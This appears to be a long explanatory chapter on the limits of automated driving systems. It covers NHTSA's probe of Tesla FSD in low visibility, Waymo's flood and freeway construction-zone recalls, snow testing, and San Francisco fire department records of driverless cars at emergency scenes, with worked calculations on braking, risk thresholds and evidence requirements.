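Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also a Level 2 system, but Tesla intends it for city streets as well as highways, including roads with cross traffic. Poor visibility is a more difficult limit, because FSD has relied on cameras alone since Tesla stopped using radar in 2021.

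NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). In one of them, a 2021 Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). The investigation initially covered 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

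NHTSA first investigated whether FSD could detect and respond to reduced visibility. Its engineering analysis concentrates on whether FSD detects when its cameras' visibility is too poor and alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla has since updated the detection software, but that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data made them hard to identify.

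An alert has to come early to be useful. A car travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) in fog with 60 m of visibility covers that distance in about two seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 m to stop. The car could stop within 60 m only if it were travelling at about 43 mph or less. The system therefore needs to warn the driver or slow down while the fog is still thickening, before it can no longer detect the car ahead.

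On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The request asks which conditions the software cannot recognise and how often the software misses poor visibility or reports it wrongly. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed the chime. Frequent false alarms are one plausible reason, but drivers are more likely to miss a yellow alert with no chime when vision is degraded.

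NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. In a letter, it asks Tesla to explain public statements that could have encouraged this misunderstanding. Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had posted that it "can operate in all conditions". Such statements worsen the judgement of drivers who have to decide where the system is suitable. At the time of the letter, the investigation was still an engineering analysis, and NHTSA had not decided whether there was a defect.

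### Restricting the road or watching the driver

General Motors, by contrast, limits Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, to roads that GM has mapped and approved, initially divided highways with ramps. Drivers cannot switch the system on when they are on any other road. According to the NTSB, Super Cruise also monitors the driver by tracking their head position with an infrared camera on the steering column.

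The crashes above suggest what a limit to approved freeways and a camera that monitors attention could each have prevented:

| Crash | Limit to approved freeways | Camera that monitors attention |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | Would have kept Autopilot off | Likely to help if the driver was looking away |
| Delray Beach | Would have kept Autopilot off | Might have helped, but only with a warning within a few seconds |
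| Mountain View | Would have allowed Autopilot | Likely to help, since the driver was probably looking at his phone |
| FSD in poor visibility | Little help, since fog and glare also occur on freeways | Would help only if the driver could see the danger in time |

A road limit is easier to verify. An inspector can drive onto an unapproved road and check whether the system switches on, and the limit works even if the driver is tired or distracted. But it helps only if the system can handle the approved roads. GM has since added some undivided highways, where vehicles can cross, so Super Cruise now needs other protection against crashes like the one in Williston. Even on freeways, most Level 2 systems could not stay in their lane on curves in 2018 tests by the American Automobile Association that NTSB cites.

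Driver monitoring can work on every road, but its value depends on what the car measures and how quickly it reacts. A car that only detects a hand on the wheel can tell little about where the driver is looking. NTSB cites a NHTSA study in which drivers were more attentive when the system prompted them after two seconds of disengagement instead of seven. Alerts that combined a visual signal with a sound or vibration also worked better than a single signal. These results do not measure how many crashes such alerts prevent. NHTSA has found that drivers usually have less than three seconds to react before a crash, so even a good alert may come too late.

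The NTSB investigations cannot show how much either measure reduces the crash rate, because they cover four crashes and not the miles driven without one. A comparison of Super Cruise and Autopilot would have to use the same types of road, since freeways have fewer fatal crashes per mile than other roads. It would also have to include driving done while a map keeps the system off, since the benefit of the restriction depends on how safely people drive without the system.

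## Floods, snow and other weather

A map can keep a system like Super Cruise off unsuitable roads, but weather can make an approved road unsuitable during a trip. A storm may leave one street wet and put half a metre of water in an underpass two blocks away, and a city-wide forecast won't show the difference. Bad weather also affects sensors, tyres and other drivers at the same time, so a car often needs more room to stop while its sensors have a shorter range.

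### What weather does to sensors and tyres

Drops on a camera lens blur the image, wet asphalt reflects headlights, and snow hides lane markings. Cameras also lose contrast in fog and glare. This weakness prompted NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's camera-only system.

Lidar's laser pulses bounce off raindrops, snowflakes and spray, so the cloud of spray or snow behind a truck can look like a solid object. Fog weakens the pulses in both directions. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. A pulse that travels that far and back keeps only 0.05² = 0.25% of the strength it would have in clear air.

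Radar waves are about 4 mm long, thousands of times longer than lidar's, and most rain weakens them only slightly over the distances that matter in a city. But radar gives a coarser picture, and wet snow on the sensor's cover can block the signal. Combining cameras, lidar and radar helps because they fail in different ways. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a system that combines them and uses heating elements and automatic cleaning to keep them clear.

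None of the three can see the bottom of muddy water. A car with a detailed map could in principle estimate the depth by comparing the height of the water with the mapped height of the road, but this would not show whether the current had washed the road away.

Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake. The greatest possible deceleration is *μg*, where *μ* is the friction between tyre and road and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With typical values for *μ*, the formula used earlier for weak brakes gives these distances from 50 km/h, again leaving aside reaction time:

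| Surface | Friction *μ* | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 14 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 20 m |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 49 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 98 m |

A car on packed snow can get back to the 14 m distance by slowing to about 27 km/h. Slowing down makes sense on a slippery road, but it is the wrong response to deep water because the car can float. Once water reaches the underside of a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, every further 10 cm of depth can support about 800 kg. If the car weighs two tonnes, it could float when the water is 25 cm above its underside, at least until it leaked, and its tyres would lose most of their grip before it floated.

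### The San Antonio recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*).

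Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The company said the defect was that its vehicles, when on higher-speed roads, tended to "slow but not stop" for a lane that might be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system, so newer hardware alone had not fixed the problem.

As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and new maps to keep its cars away from times and places where they were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. "Approved" presumably means approved by Waymo, since NHTSA does not approve operating areas. The recall did not take the whole fleet off the road, although CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that Waymo had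 pulled all 3,791 vehicles.

Restricting where and when the cars could drive was quick, but it did not change what a car would do if it still reached a flood. NHTSA treated the restriction as temporary and told Waymo, in a letter dated 11 May (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026), to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

The remedy was also limited to higher-speed roads. A fast road leaves a car less time to react, but a car can get stuck on a slow street too. About two weeks before the recall incident, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo car in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). Waymo's chronology for NHTSA starts with the later incident.

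### Whether the tighter scope held

The new restrictions failed to keep Waymo's cars out of floodwater in Atlanta, Georgia, on 20 May. One weather station there measured 4.27 inches of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). The rain averaged 54 mm per hour, about seven times the threshold for heavy rain in AVSC's vocabulary.

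Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that one of its empty cars got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers had activated its weather controls (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes another car, which was carrying the newspaper's videographer Rachael Knudsen. It got stuck three times:

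1. The car tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out.
2. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes, and then got out by itself.
3. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through easily. An agent had to reverse it again.

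A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours. Knudsen's account suggests problems beyond the one in the recall. At the first flood, the car drove into the hazard while trying to reach a safe place to stop. At the second, it apparently did not slow down, so it may have failed to detect the water or misjudged its depth. A fix that made cars stop for detected water might not have prevented either failure.

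Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that the flood temporarily delayed "a handful" of others. Many human drivers got stuck too, so the incidents are not evidence that Waymo's cars did worse than people, but they show that the interim remedy relied on a warning that might not come. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

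Waymo then suspended service more widely. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) lists Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, although service had resumed in some of them by the time of the report. San Antonio waited much longer for service to return. Waymo's cars were driving there again in mid-May, but without passengers, as Pope and Salazar (2026) reported in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*.

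Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September for people on a waiting list and opened the service to everyone on 14 October. By then it had adjusted its weather alerts, audited flood-prone areas, and updated the software to detect water better and route around it. Waymo said it had fixed the issues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether these changes are the final remedy that Waymo still had to provide to NHTSA as of May.

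The next major test came in San Francisco on 18 November, when the city centre received 58.7 mm of rain. That was the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as in an average November. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One stopped in the shallower lane, blocking traffic that could still have used it.

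This may have been a different failure from the one in San Antonio. A car that stops at the edge of deep water is doing what the recalled cars failed to do, even if it blocks the street. But at least one car was stuck in a flooded stretch, and it is unclear from the reports how deep the water was when it entered. An outsider cannot tell how much the software had improved without the cars' logs or a count of the flooded streets they avoided. The scope was still too wide for the storm, because cars were on the road when those streets flooded.

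### Deciding when to suspend service

Waymo can suspend service before a storm without changing its declared domain. The difficulty is deciding when, and over how large an area.

Official warnings can trigger a pause in service. Waymo paused its Bay Area service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning early that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In Atlanta the flood came before any warning. On 18 November, by contrast, Waymo had been monitoring the storm for hours and had already reduced its fleet, but it did not suspend service until shortly after 11 a.m.

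A company needs enough warning to get its vehicles off the streets before a flood. If the port-city taxis need up to 30 minutes to finish their trips and another 20 to reach a depot, a warning 15 minutes before the flood is too late for many of them. Those taxis would need somewhere closer to wait, preferably on high ground that the company has checked in advance. An ordinary parking place may not be good enough, as the example of Knudsen's car shows.

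Five days after the November flood, Waymo acted much earlier, announcing on Sunday, 22 November, that it would suspend its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday. Its reasons included forecasts of a severe atmospheric river (a long band of moist air that can bring heavy rain) and "historic King Tides", the highest tides of the year, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had been discussing the forecast with Waymo for several days. The company planned to restore service gradually as the weather improved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

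By Monday, forecasters expected less rain and wind than Lurie had first warned of, World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reports. The sea still flooded parts of San Francisco and nearby Pacifica, where people waded through knee-deep water. The water level in San Francisco was the highest for November in more than 40 years, according to The Straits Times' *‘King tide’ waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (2026). The flooding partly justified the pause, but the pause may have covered more of the Bay Area than necessary. Tides are predictable, and the low-lying streets they threaten are known, so a company could close those streets on its map and keep serving higher ground.

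Rain is harder to plan for in this way because nobody knows exactly which streets will flood. Suppose 2% of street sections flood, and a trip uses 50 sections. If the flooded sections were scattered at random, the probability of meeting at least one would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Floods tend to cluster in low places, so the true figure would usually be lower. Cars can also avoid water that the company knows about. Waymo says its cars measure the weather as they drive and share the readings with the rest of the local fleet. If one car encounters a flooded street, the others could then avoid it, although the first car still has to respond correctly.

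A simple rule from decision theory shows how many false alarms a company should accept. If a pause costs *C*, a flood that catches the fleet on the road costs *L*, and a pause avoids all of that loss, the company should pause when the probability of a flood, *p*, satisfies

p > C / L.

Suppose a one-day pause costs the port-city company €60,000 in lost fares, and a flood with its taxis on the road would cause €1.2 million in damage and disruption. The company should then pause whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 5%. If it pauses for many storms just above that threshold, each decision will be right, but about 19 of every 20 pauses will turn out to be unnecessary.

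Much of the damage may fall on other people, such as patients waiting for a blocked ambulance. If the company counts only €400,000 of the loss as its own, it will wait until the probability exceeds 15%. This is a good reason for city officials to take part in the decision, as they did before the second November storm.

A pause also burdens riders, who may have to find another way home. Some will drive themselves in the same rain. Announcing the pause the day before, rather than during the storm, gives riders time to plan and makes them less likely to be left without a ride when other cars are scarce.

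Refusing new trips does not help passengers who are already on board, so a company has to reserve enough staff and replacement cars for them before it suspends service. On 18 November, the passenger Amy Gutiérrez was stuck at a flooded junction for half an hour before Waymo staff remotely moved her car to the right-hand lane. In Atlanta, Waymo's app initially showed Knudsen a 54-minute wait for roadside help. After she spoke to an agent, an Uber with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes.

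### Adding snow

Waymo is trying to make its cars able to handle snow. Its October 2025 method has four steps: study the varieties of winter weather, design a system for them, test it, and open service under rules for local conditions. The company distinguishes falling snow from what lies on the road, because a light dusting, slush and ice call for different driving.

The software is meant to classify the surface as snow, slush, ice or normal road. When the car detects less grip, it slows down and changes how it accelerates and brakes. This helps if the car detects ice early, but a car that detects it only when its wheels slip may already be going too fast to stop.

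By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, in places including upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also practises skids on closed courses and simulates rare events such as the unusual snowfall in New Orleans the previous winter. The road miles can reveal many problems, but they are too few to establish a low crash rate. Waymo's safety page gives an average human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles in snow without an injury crash to show that its rate there was lower. A benchmark for human drivers in snow would be fairer and probably higher, but Waymo would also need separate evidence for ice and slush.

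Waymo opened its Denver service to riders in September 2026, but the Los Angeles Times reported on 23 November that the company was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions. The opening therefore did not mean that Waymo was ready to carry passengers in snow. Waymo can run the service on clear days and suspend it when snow is likely, but under a cautious forecast rule it will lose far more days of service in Denver than in Phoenix.

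## Construction zones

Roadworks move the lanes themselves, whereas snow can only hide the markings. A crew may guide vehicles across the old markings, close a ramp or send traffic in both directions down one side of the road, and the layout may change again the next night.

When construction changes a road, a car's detailed map of it becomes wrong, often in places where people are working in the road. Painted lines may remain after cones have replaced them, so the car has to ignore the markings it normally follows. Temporary signs can also contradict permanent ones, for example when a "ramp closed" board stands beside a green sign that still points up the ramp. Most human drivers know the temporary instruction takes priority. Software needs the same rule and has to recognise when it applies.

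Software can detect single cones more easily than the line they form. US guidance lets road crews leave gaps between cones of up to two feet for each mile per hour of the speed limit, or 130 feet (about 40 m) on a 65 mph freeway. Drivers treat such a row of cones as a barrier, but software that treats each cone only as an object to avoid will find enough room to drive between them.

A developer can exclude work zones from the ODD, as the port-city taxi company did and as Mercedes-Benz did when California first approved Drive Pilot. Waymo lists no such exclusion. An exclusion keeps a car out only if the car recognises the zone or the company knows about it in advance.

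### Cones and concrete on city streets

In May 2021, a driverless Waymo minivan in Chandler, near Phoenix, stopped at a turn because cones closed a lane of the road it was about to enter. Its passenger, Joel Johnson, filmed the car as it waited for help, started moving again, and then stopped in the road. A Waymo employee then reached the car and took the wheel. Waymo later acknowledged that a remote assistant had given the car incorrect guidance.

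In August 2023, a Cruise car with no passengers drove into wet concrete on a San Francisco street and got stuck. A city spokeswoman said the construction crew had put out cones and posted workers with flags at each end of the block.

The Waymo car stopped at a closure it could have driven past, while the Cruise car drove into one it should have avoided. A developer can make cars more cautious around cones, but they will stop unnecessarily more often unless they get better at working out which lanes are open. Either mistake usually causes a delay or some damage on a city street, but on a freeway, a car that stops in a live lane may cause a high-speed crash behind it, and one that enters the closure may hit a worker.

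### The freeway entries of April and May 2026

Waymo knew that freeway roadworks would be difficult. When the company launched freeway rides in November 2025, Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, had mentioned that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction issues are different there.

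According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The closures were planned, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

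On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones from an open freeway lane into the closed lanes next to it. Keeping the cars off closed ramps would not have prevented this, because they were already on an open part of the freeway. Their presence there also shows that the April restrictions had ended by then or had never applied to the Bay Area.

Elliot Slade, who rode through a work zone that month with his fiancée, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up. It eventually pulled off the highway into a residential neighbourhood.

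Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to issue a recall. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system, the only ones then capable of driverless freeway driving.

### Two causes and how they interact

Waymo said the defect occurred because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or "inappropriately" prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a failure to detect and the second a failure to respond, but a combination of the two can also lead a car into a closed lane.

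A simplified planner shows how. Suppose a truck ahead brakes sharply, and the car can either stay behind it or move into the next lane. Let *H* be the cost that the software assigns to staying, *Z* the cost of entering a closed lane, and *p* its estimate of the probability that the lane is closed. If the lane is otherwise clear, a planner that minimises expected cost changes lanes when

p · Z < H.

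With *Z* = 100 and *H* = 40, the car enters the lane if *p* is below 0.4. A car that has detected some cones but puts the probability that they mark a closure at only 30% will therefore drive between them. Closed lanes tend to have no traffic, so a planner that has not recognised the closure tends to rate them as a good escape route.

The developer could improve recognition so that *p* rises to 0.7, which would raise the expected cost of entering to 70. Doubling *Z* instead would raise it to 60, even if *p* stays at 0.3. But if *Z* is too high, the car may hit the truck when it could have escaped into an empty closed lane. The right value of *Z* depends on whether workers are in the lane, which the car may not be able to tell in time.

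### The remedy and the return to freeways

According to the first version of the filing, which NHTSA dates to 17 June, Waymo had not yet deployed the full remedy and was relying in the meantime on its "latest scope of operation", which kept the cars off freeways.

The amended version of 2 July describes software that recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. The software also responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also introduced procedures for identifying planned zones and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that has entered a construction zone.

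Slowing down makes remote help more useful. If an assistant takes ten seconds to understand the scene, a car travels about 290 m in that time at 65 mph and about 110 m at 25 mph.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every affected car by 29 June. *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of freeway rides on 29 July. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a weaker source, says the rides started in Phoenix.

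In an ordinary recall, the number of repaired vehicles is a reasonable measure of progress because a new part usually works once fitted. Waymo reached 100% in two weeks in this recall, but that meant only that every car had the new software.

### The November closures and withdrawal

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) attributes that date to the California DMV. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

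The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May events, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets the same day, although the order applied only in California. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

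Waymo filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall, numbered 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system. The filing includes incidents that the DMV had not mentioned publicly. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, after which Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

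The DMV's three cars may be the same three cars as in the filing, but with a different date. If both dates are right, the two groups are separate, and the Burlingame cars are among the earlier eight.

As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and had no freeway service, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### What the restrictions and the fixes achieved

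| Entries into closures | Waymo's response | Next entries |
|---|---|---|
| Six in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April | Restricted freeway driving, then improved awareness of closures | Seven in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| Seven in the Bay Area on 18 May | Restricted freeway driving again, then deployed new software and procedures | At least eight from 1 October to 6 November |
| At least eight from 1 October to 6 November | Made a change to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three on 9 November |
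| Three on 9 November | Withdrew from freeways in all markets | None possible in driverless service while the withdrawal lasts |

Withdrawing from freeways worked each time because a car that is not on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. None of the improvements meant to let the cars return prevented further entries. The improvements may still have reduced the rate of entries, since Waymo's fleet and freeway service grew during the year, but the number of entries alone is not enough to establish that.

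Freeways were inside Waymo's declared domain throughout, and the domain did not exclude construction. The cars entered closed lanes because they either did not recognise the closure or gave it too little weight. A closed lane is arguably outside any ODD because ordinary traffic may not use it, which would make each entry an ODD exit, but defining the ODD that way would not have kept the cars out.

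Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the withdrawal could change the routes, length and price of trips. It also moves driving to surface streets, where human drivers have more fatal crashes per mile, though Waymo's cars may not. Even so, withdrawal was the sensible choice in November, because Waymo could not show that any remedy worked and the people most at risk were road workers, who had not chosen to take part.

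Waymo emphasises that nobody was hurt and that no car collided with anything in the closures on Highway 101. Rivers reports the same for all 11 entries in the second recall. This is only weak reassurance, because even if each entry had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 11 did.

### What evidence would justify a return

Before Waymo can return to California freeways, the DMV wants evidence that the company's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The condition as stated sets no numerical threshold, so the DMV will have to judge how much evidence is enough.

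A few months without entries should not be enough. The published accounts of the second recall mention none between the return on 25 June and 1 October. If there were none, Waymo went more than three months without one before the problem came back.

The number of closures that the cars pass safely would be more informative than the number of miles or months. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. If 25,000 of those trips passed a closed freeway lane, the cars would have passed about 143,000 closed lanes from 1 October to 9 November and entered 11, or one in 13,000. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 39,000 passes without an entry to show with 95% confidence that its new software enters closed lanes less often than that.

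Collecting the evidence would take less than two weeks at full service, but the cars would be carrying passengers past road workers during the test. It would take 78 days if specialists in test cars passed 500 closures a day. A remedy that only halved the rate would have a 22% chance of passing the test, so a demanding regulator would ask for more evidence.

The requirement is probably higher still, because entries are not independent. All 13 entries in the spring happened on just three days, which suggests that the same weakness can affect many cars, although Waymo called the autumn episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so one after another can enter the same confusing closure. A thousand passes of one well-marked closure therefore provide much less evidence than one pass of each of a thousand different closures.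 To show with 95% confidence that the software fails at fewer than 1 in 100 closures, Waymo's cars would need to pass about 300 different ones without entering any, however many cars passed each.

Simulation can supply some of this variety. Waymo could replay every known entry with the new software, then move the cones, remove a sign or make a truck brake at the same moment. The braking truck matters because the software may avoid a closure on a quiet road but drive into it when another hazard appears. Passing the replays is a minimum requirement, since software that repeats a known mistake is not ready. But it is weak evidence that the software can handle closures nobody has recorded.

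Waymo could then use supervised driving to check whether the simulated results hold on real roads. If a specialist takes over before the car reaches a closure, Waymo can simulate what the car would have done next and count it as a failure if the car would probably have entered the closure. Waymo and the DMV could agree in advance on how many such failures would delay the return, so that the results are harder to reinterpret afterwards.

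Waymo could also return in stages, starting with daytime service on a few freeways. Road crews often close freeway lanes at night, when there is less traffic, so the cars would probably encounter fewer closures during the day. But the company would then gain little experience with night-time closures, which it would need before extending its hours.

### How far shared work-zone data could help

Road agencies can publish closures so that automated vehicles don't have to discover them on their own. The US Department of Transportation supports a common format for this data, the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx). A WZDx feed can list each work zone's location, start and end times, and closed lanes, and can indicate whether the times are verified or estimated.

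Such data would help with closures like those in Phoenix. If a feed lists a ramp as closed from 9 p.m., the company can remove the ramp from its routes before the first car gets there, whether or not the car can read the sign. Waymo's June remedy already included procedures for pre-planned zones, and better data would extend them. It is unclear whether any feed listed the closure near Burlingame.

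Feeds are incomplete, though, and the closures they omit may be the hardest for a car to recognise. Suppose a car fails to recognise 2% of closures, and a feed lists 90% of all closures. If the two kinds of failure were independent, both would miss only 0.1 × 2% = 0.2% of closures, a tenfold improvement over the car alone. But emergency repairs are less likely to be in the feed and may also have fewer signs. If the car misses 10% of the unlisted closures, both miss 0.1 × 10% = 1% of all closures, which is half the car's miss rate without the feed.

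A crew may also put out its cones half an hour before the published start, or begin the closure 200 m before the planned point. Some cones and arrow boards can transmit their own location, which would reduce these discrepancies, but only where crews use them.

A company should therefore treat a closure listed in the feed as a good reason to avoid the lane, since an outdated listing would lead to a detour or a slower trip. It should not assume a lane is open just because the feed lists no closure there, so the car still has to look for cones and signs.

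Cars could also warn each other about closures, as Waymo's do about weather. But a car that has not recognised a closure cannot report it, and the cars behind it may make the same mistake. A remote assistant or the road crew would have to report the closure instead. Kelety's report and the other accounts of the November incidents do not mention a direct channel between road crews and Waymo, though one would be useful for unplanned closures.

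When part of a freeway stays open, as on 18 May, routing alone cannot keep a car out of a closed lane, even if the feed is accurate. The car has to stay in its own lane while other vehicles brake and merge around it. The feed can help it do so by raising *p*, the planner's estimate of the probability that the next lane is closed. In the earlier example, a reliable listing would bring *p* close to 1, and the cost of staying behind the braking truck would have to exceed about 100, instead of 30, before the car changed lanes.

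## Emergency scenes and traffic directed by people

Road crews plan most lane closures in advance, but a fire engine at a house fire may block a street without warning. A police officer at the corner may wave drivers through a red light or turn them back at a green one. The street is still inside the geofence, and its speed limit, weather and road type still meet the ODD's conditions.

A car normally relies on signs and signals, but a person directing traffic at an emergency scene overrides them by gesture or voice. In California, drivers must follow a traffic officer's directions and yield to emergency vehicles with lights and sirens on, as the City and County of San Francisco (2023) pointed out in a letter to NHTSA about Cruise.

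### A fire scene in the safety case

UL describes a fire scene in which responders, victims and onlookers move about without regard for normal road use. Hoses lie in the street, burning debris falls and the traffic lights have lost power. Injured people at the building's exits are calling driverless taxis to take them to urgent care, so the taxi company's own dispatch system could send more cars into the scene. The company could refuse those pickups only once it knew about the fire.

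The scene is part of the safety case unless the developer specifically disclaims operation in such unstructured surroundings. UL does not require the car to provide full service there, but its rule on exclusions still applies. Stopping in the lane, the fallback in UL's snow example, is a poor one at a fire because the stopped car may keep an engine from reaching the building. An exclusion therefore saves the developer little work, because the car still has to do most of the following:

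1. Notice the scene from lights, sirens, cones, tape, hoses or a crowd, ideally before it enters the block.
2. Work out who has authority. Firefighters and police officers do, while an onlooker who waves usually does not. After a crash, though, a passer-by may direct traffic until the police arrive.
3. Read the instruction, which may be a raised palm, a hand-held stop sign, a flare or a shout.
4. Yield or take another route without crossing a hose or blocking the next engine.
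5. Let responders move it if it cannot leave by itself.

### San Francisco's fire records

On 5 April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire came up behind a rubbish truck stopped in its lane. A driverless Cruise car approached from the other direction and stopped beside the truck. The engine could not pass until the rubbish collector came running and moved the truck, according to the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports.

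By 8 August 2023, the department had written 55 reports about driverless cars, most of them since May (Mission Local, 2023). In June it had renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp et al., 2023) gives a figure of about 50 for 2023 and lists five types of incident: obstructing travel to an emergency, blocking a fire station, intruding into a scene, coming into contact with or narrowly missing people or equipment, and driving unpredictably near a scene. The city's letter listed more than 43 reports about Cruise alone.

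The city's accounts include failures at each of the five tasks:

| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notice the scene | On 21 March 2023, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught a fallen trolleybus wire on their roofs and dragged it uphill |
| Work out who has authority | At parades and similar events, Cruise cars tried to go around officers who were holding back traffic |
| Read the instruction | On 22 January 2023, a Cruise car kept advancing towards firefighters and hoses despite shouts and a fist on its bonnet, until a firefighter smashed its window |
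| Yield or reroute | On 12 June 2022, a driverless car stopped at hoses full of water, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph |
| Let responders move it | On 9 May 2023, a Waymo car blocked a fire truck that was backing into its station, and a Waymo agent said that neither the firefighter nor the agent could move it |

The car that drove over the hoses had stopped first, so it had probably detected something in the road. In April 2023, a Cruise car stopped at the cones around a fire drill and then drove in through the stream of water. In both cases, the software apparently needed a better rule about what to do next more than it needed better detection.

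Responders sometimes needed a long time to get a car out of the way. The city's letter cites a Cruise car that stayed at a fire scene for 30 minutes and another that took 17 minutes to clear. Cruise was only partly responsible for the second delay. According to Mission Local, firefighters had put a cone on the bonnet to keep the car still and refused to remove it until somebody came to move the car in person.

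Cruise said its cars understood directions from traffic officers, but city staff said they saw cars fail to do so daily. Both companies blamed some of the incidents on mistakes by their remote assistants. By October 2023, both had also reported software improvements, but the city thought it was too early to know whether these worked, according to SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023). One fire official told Mission Local that the companies had made every effort to be good partners but "do not have a good product."

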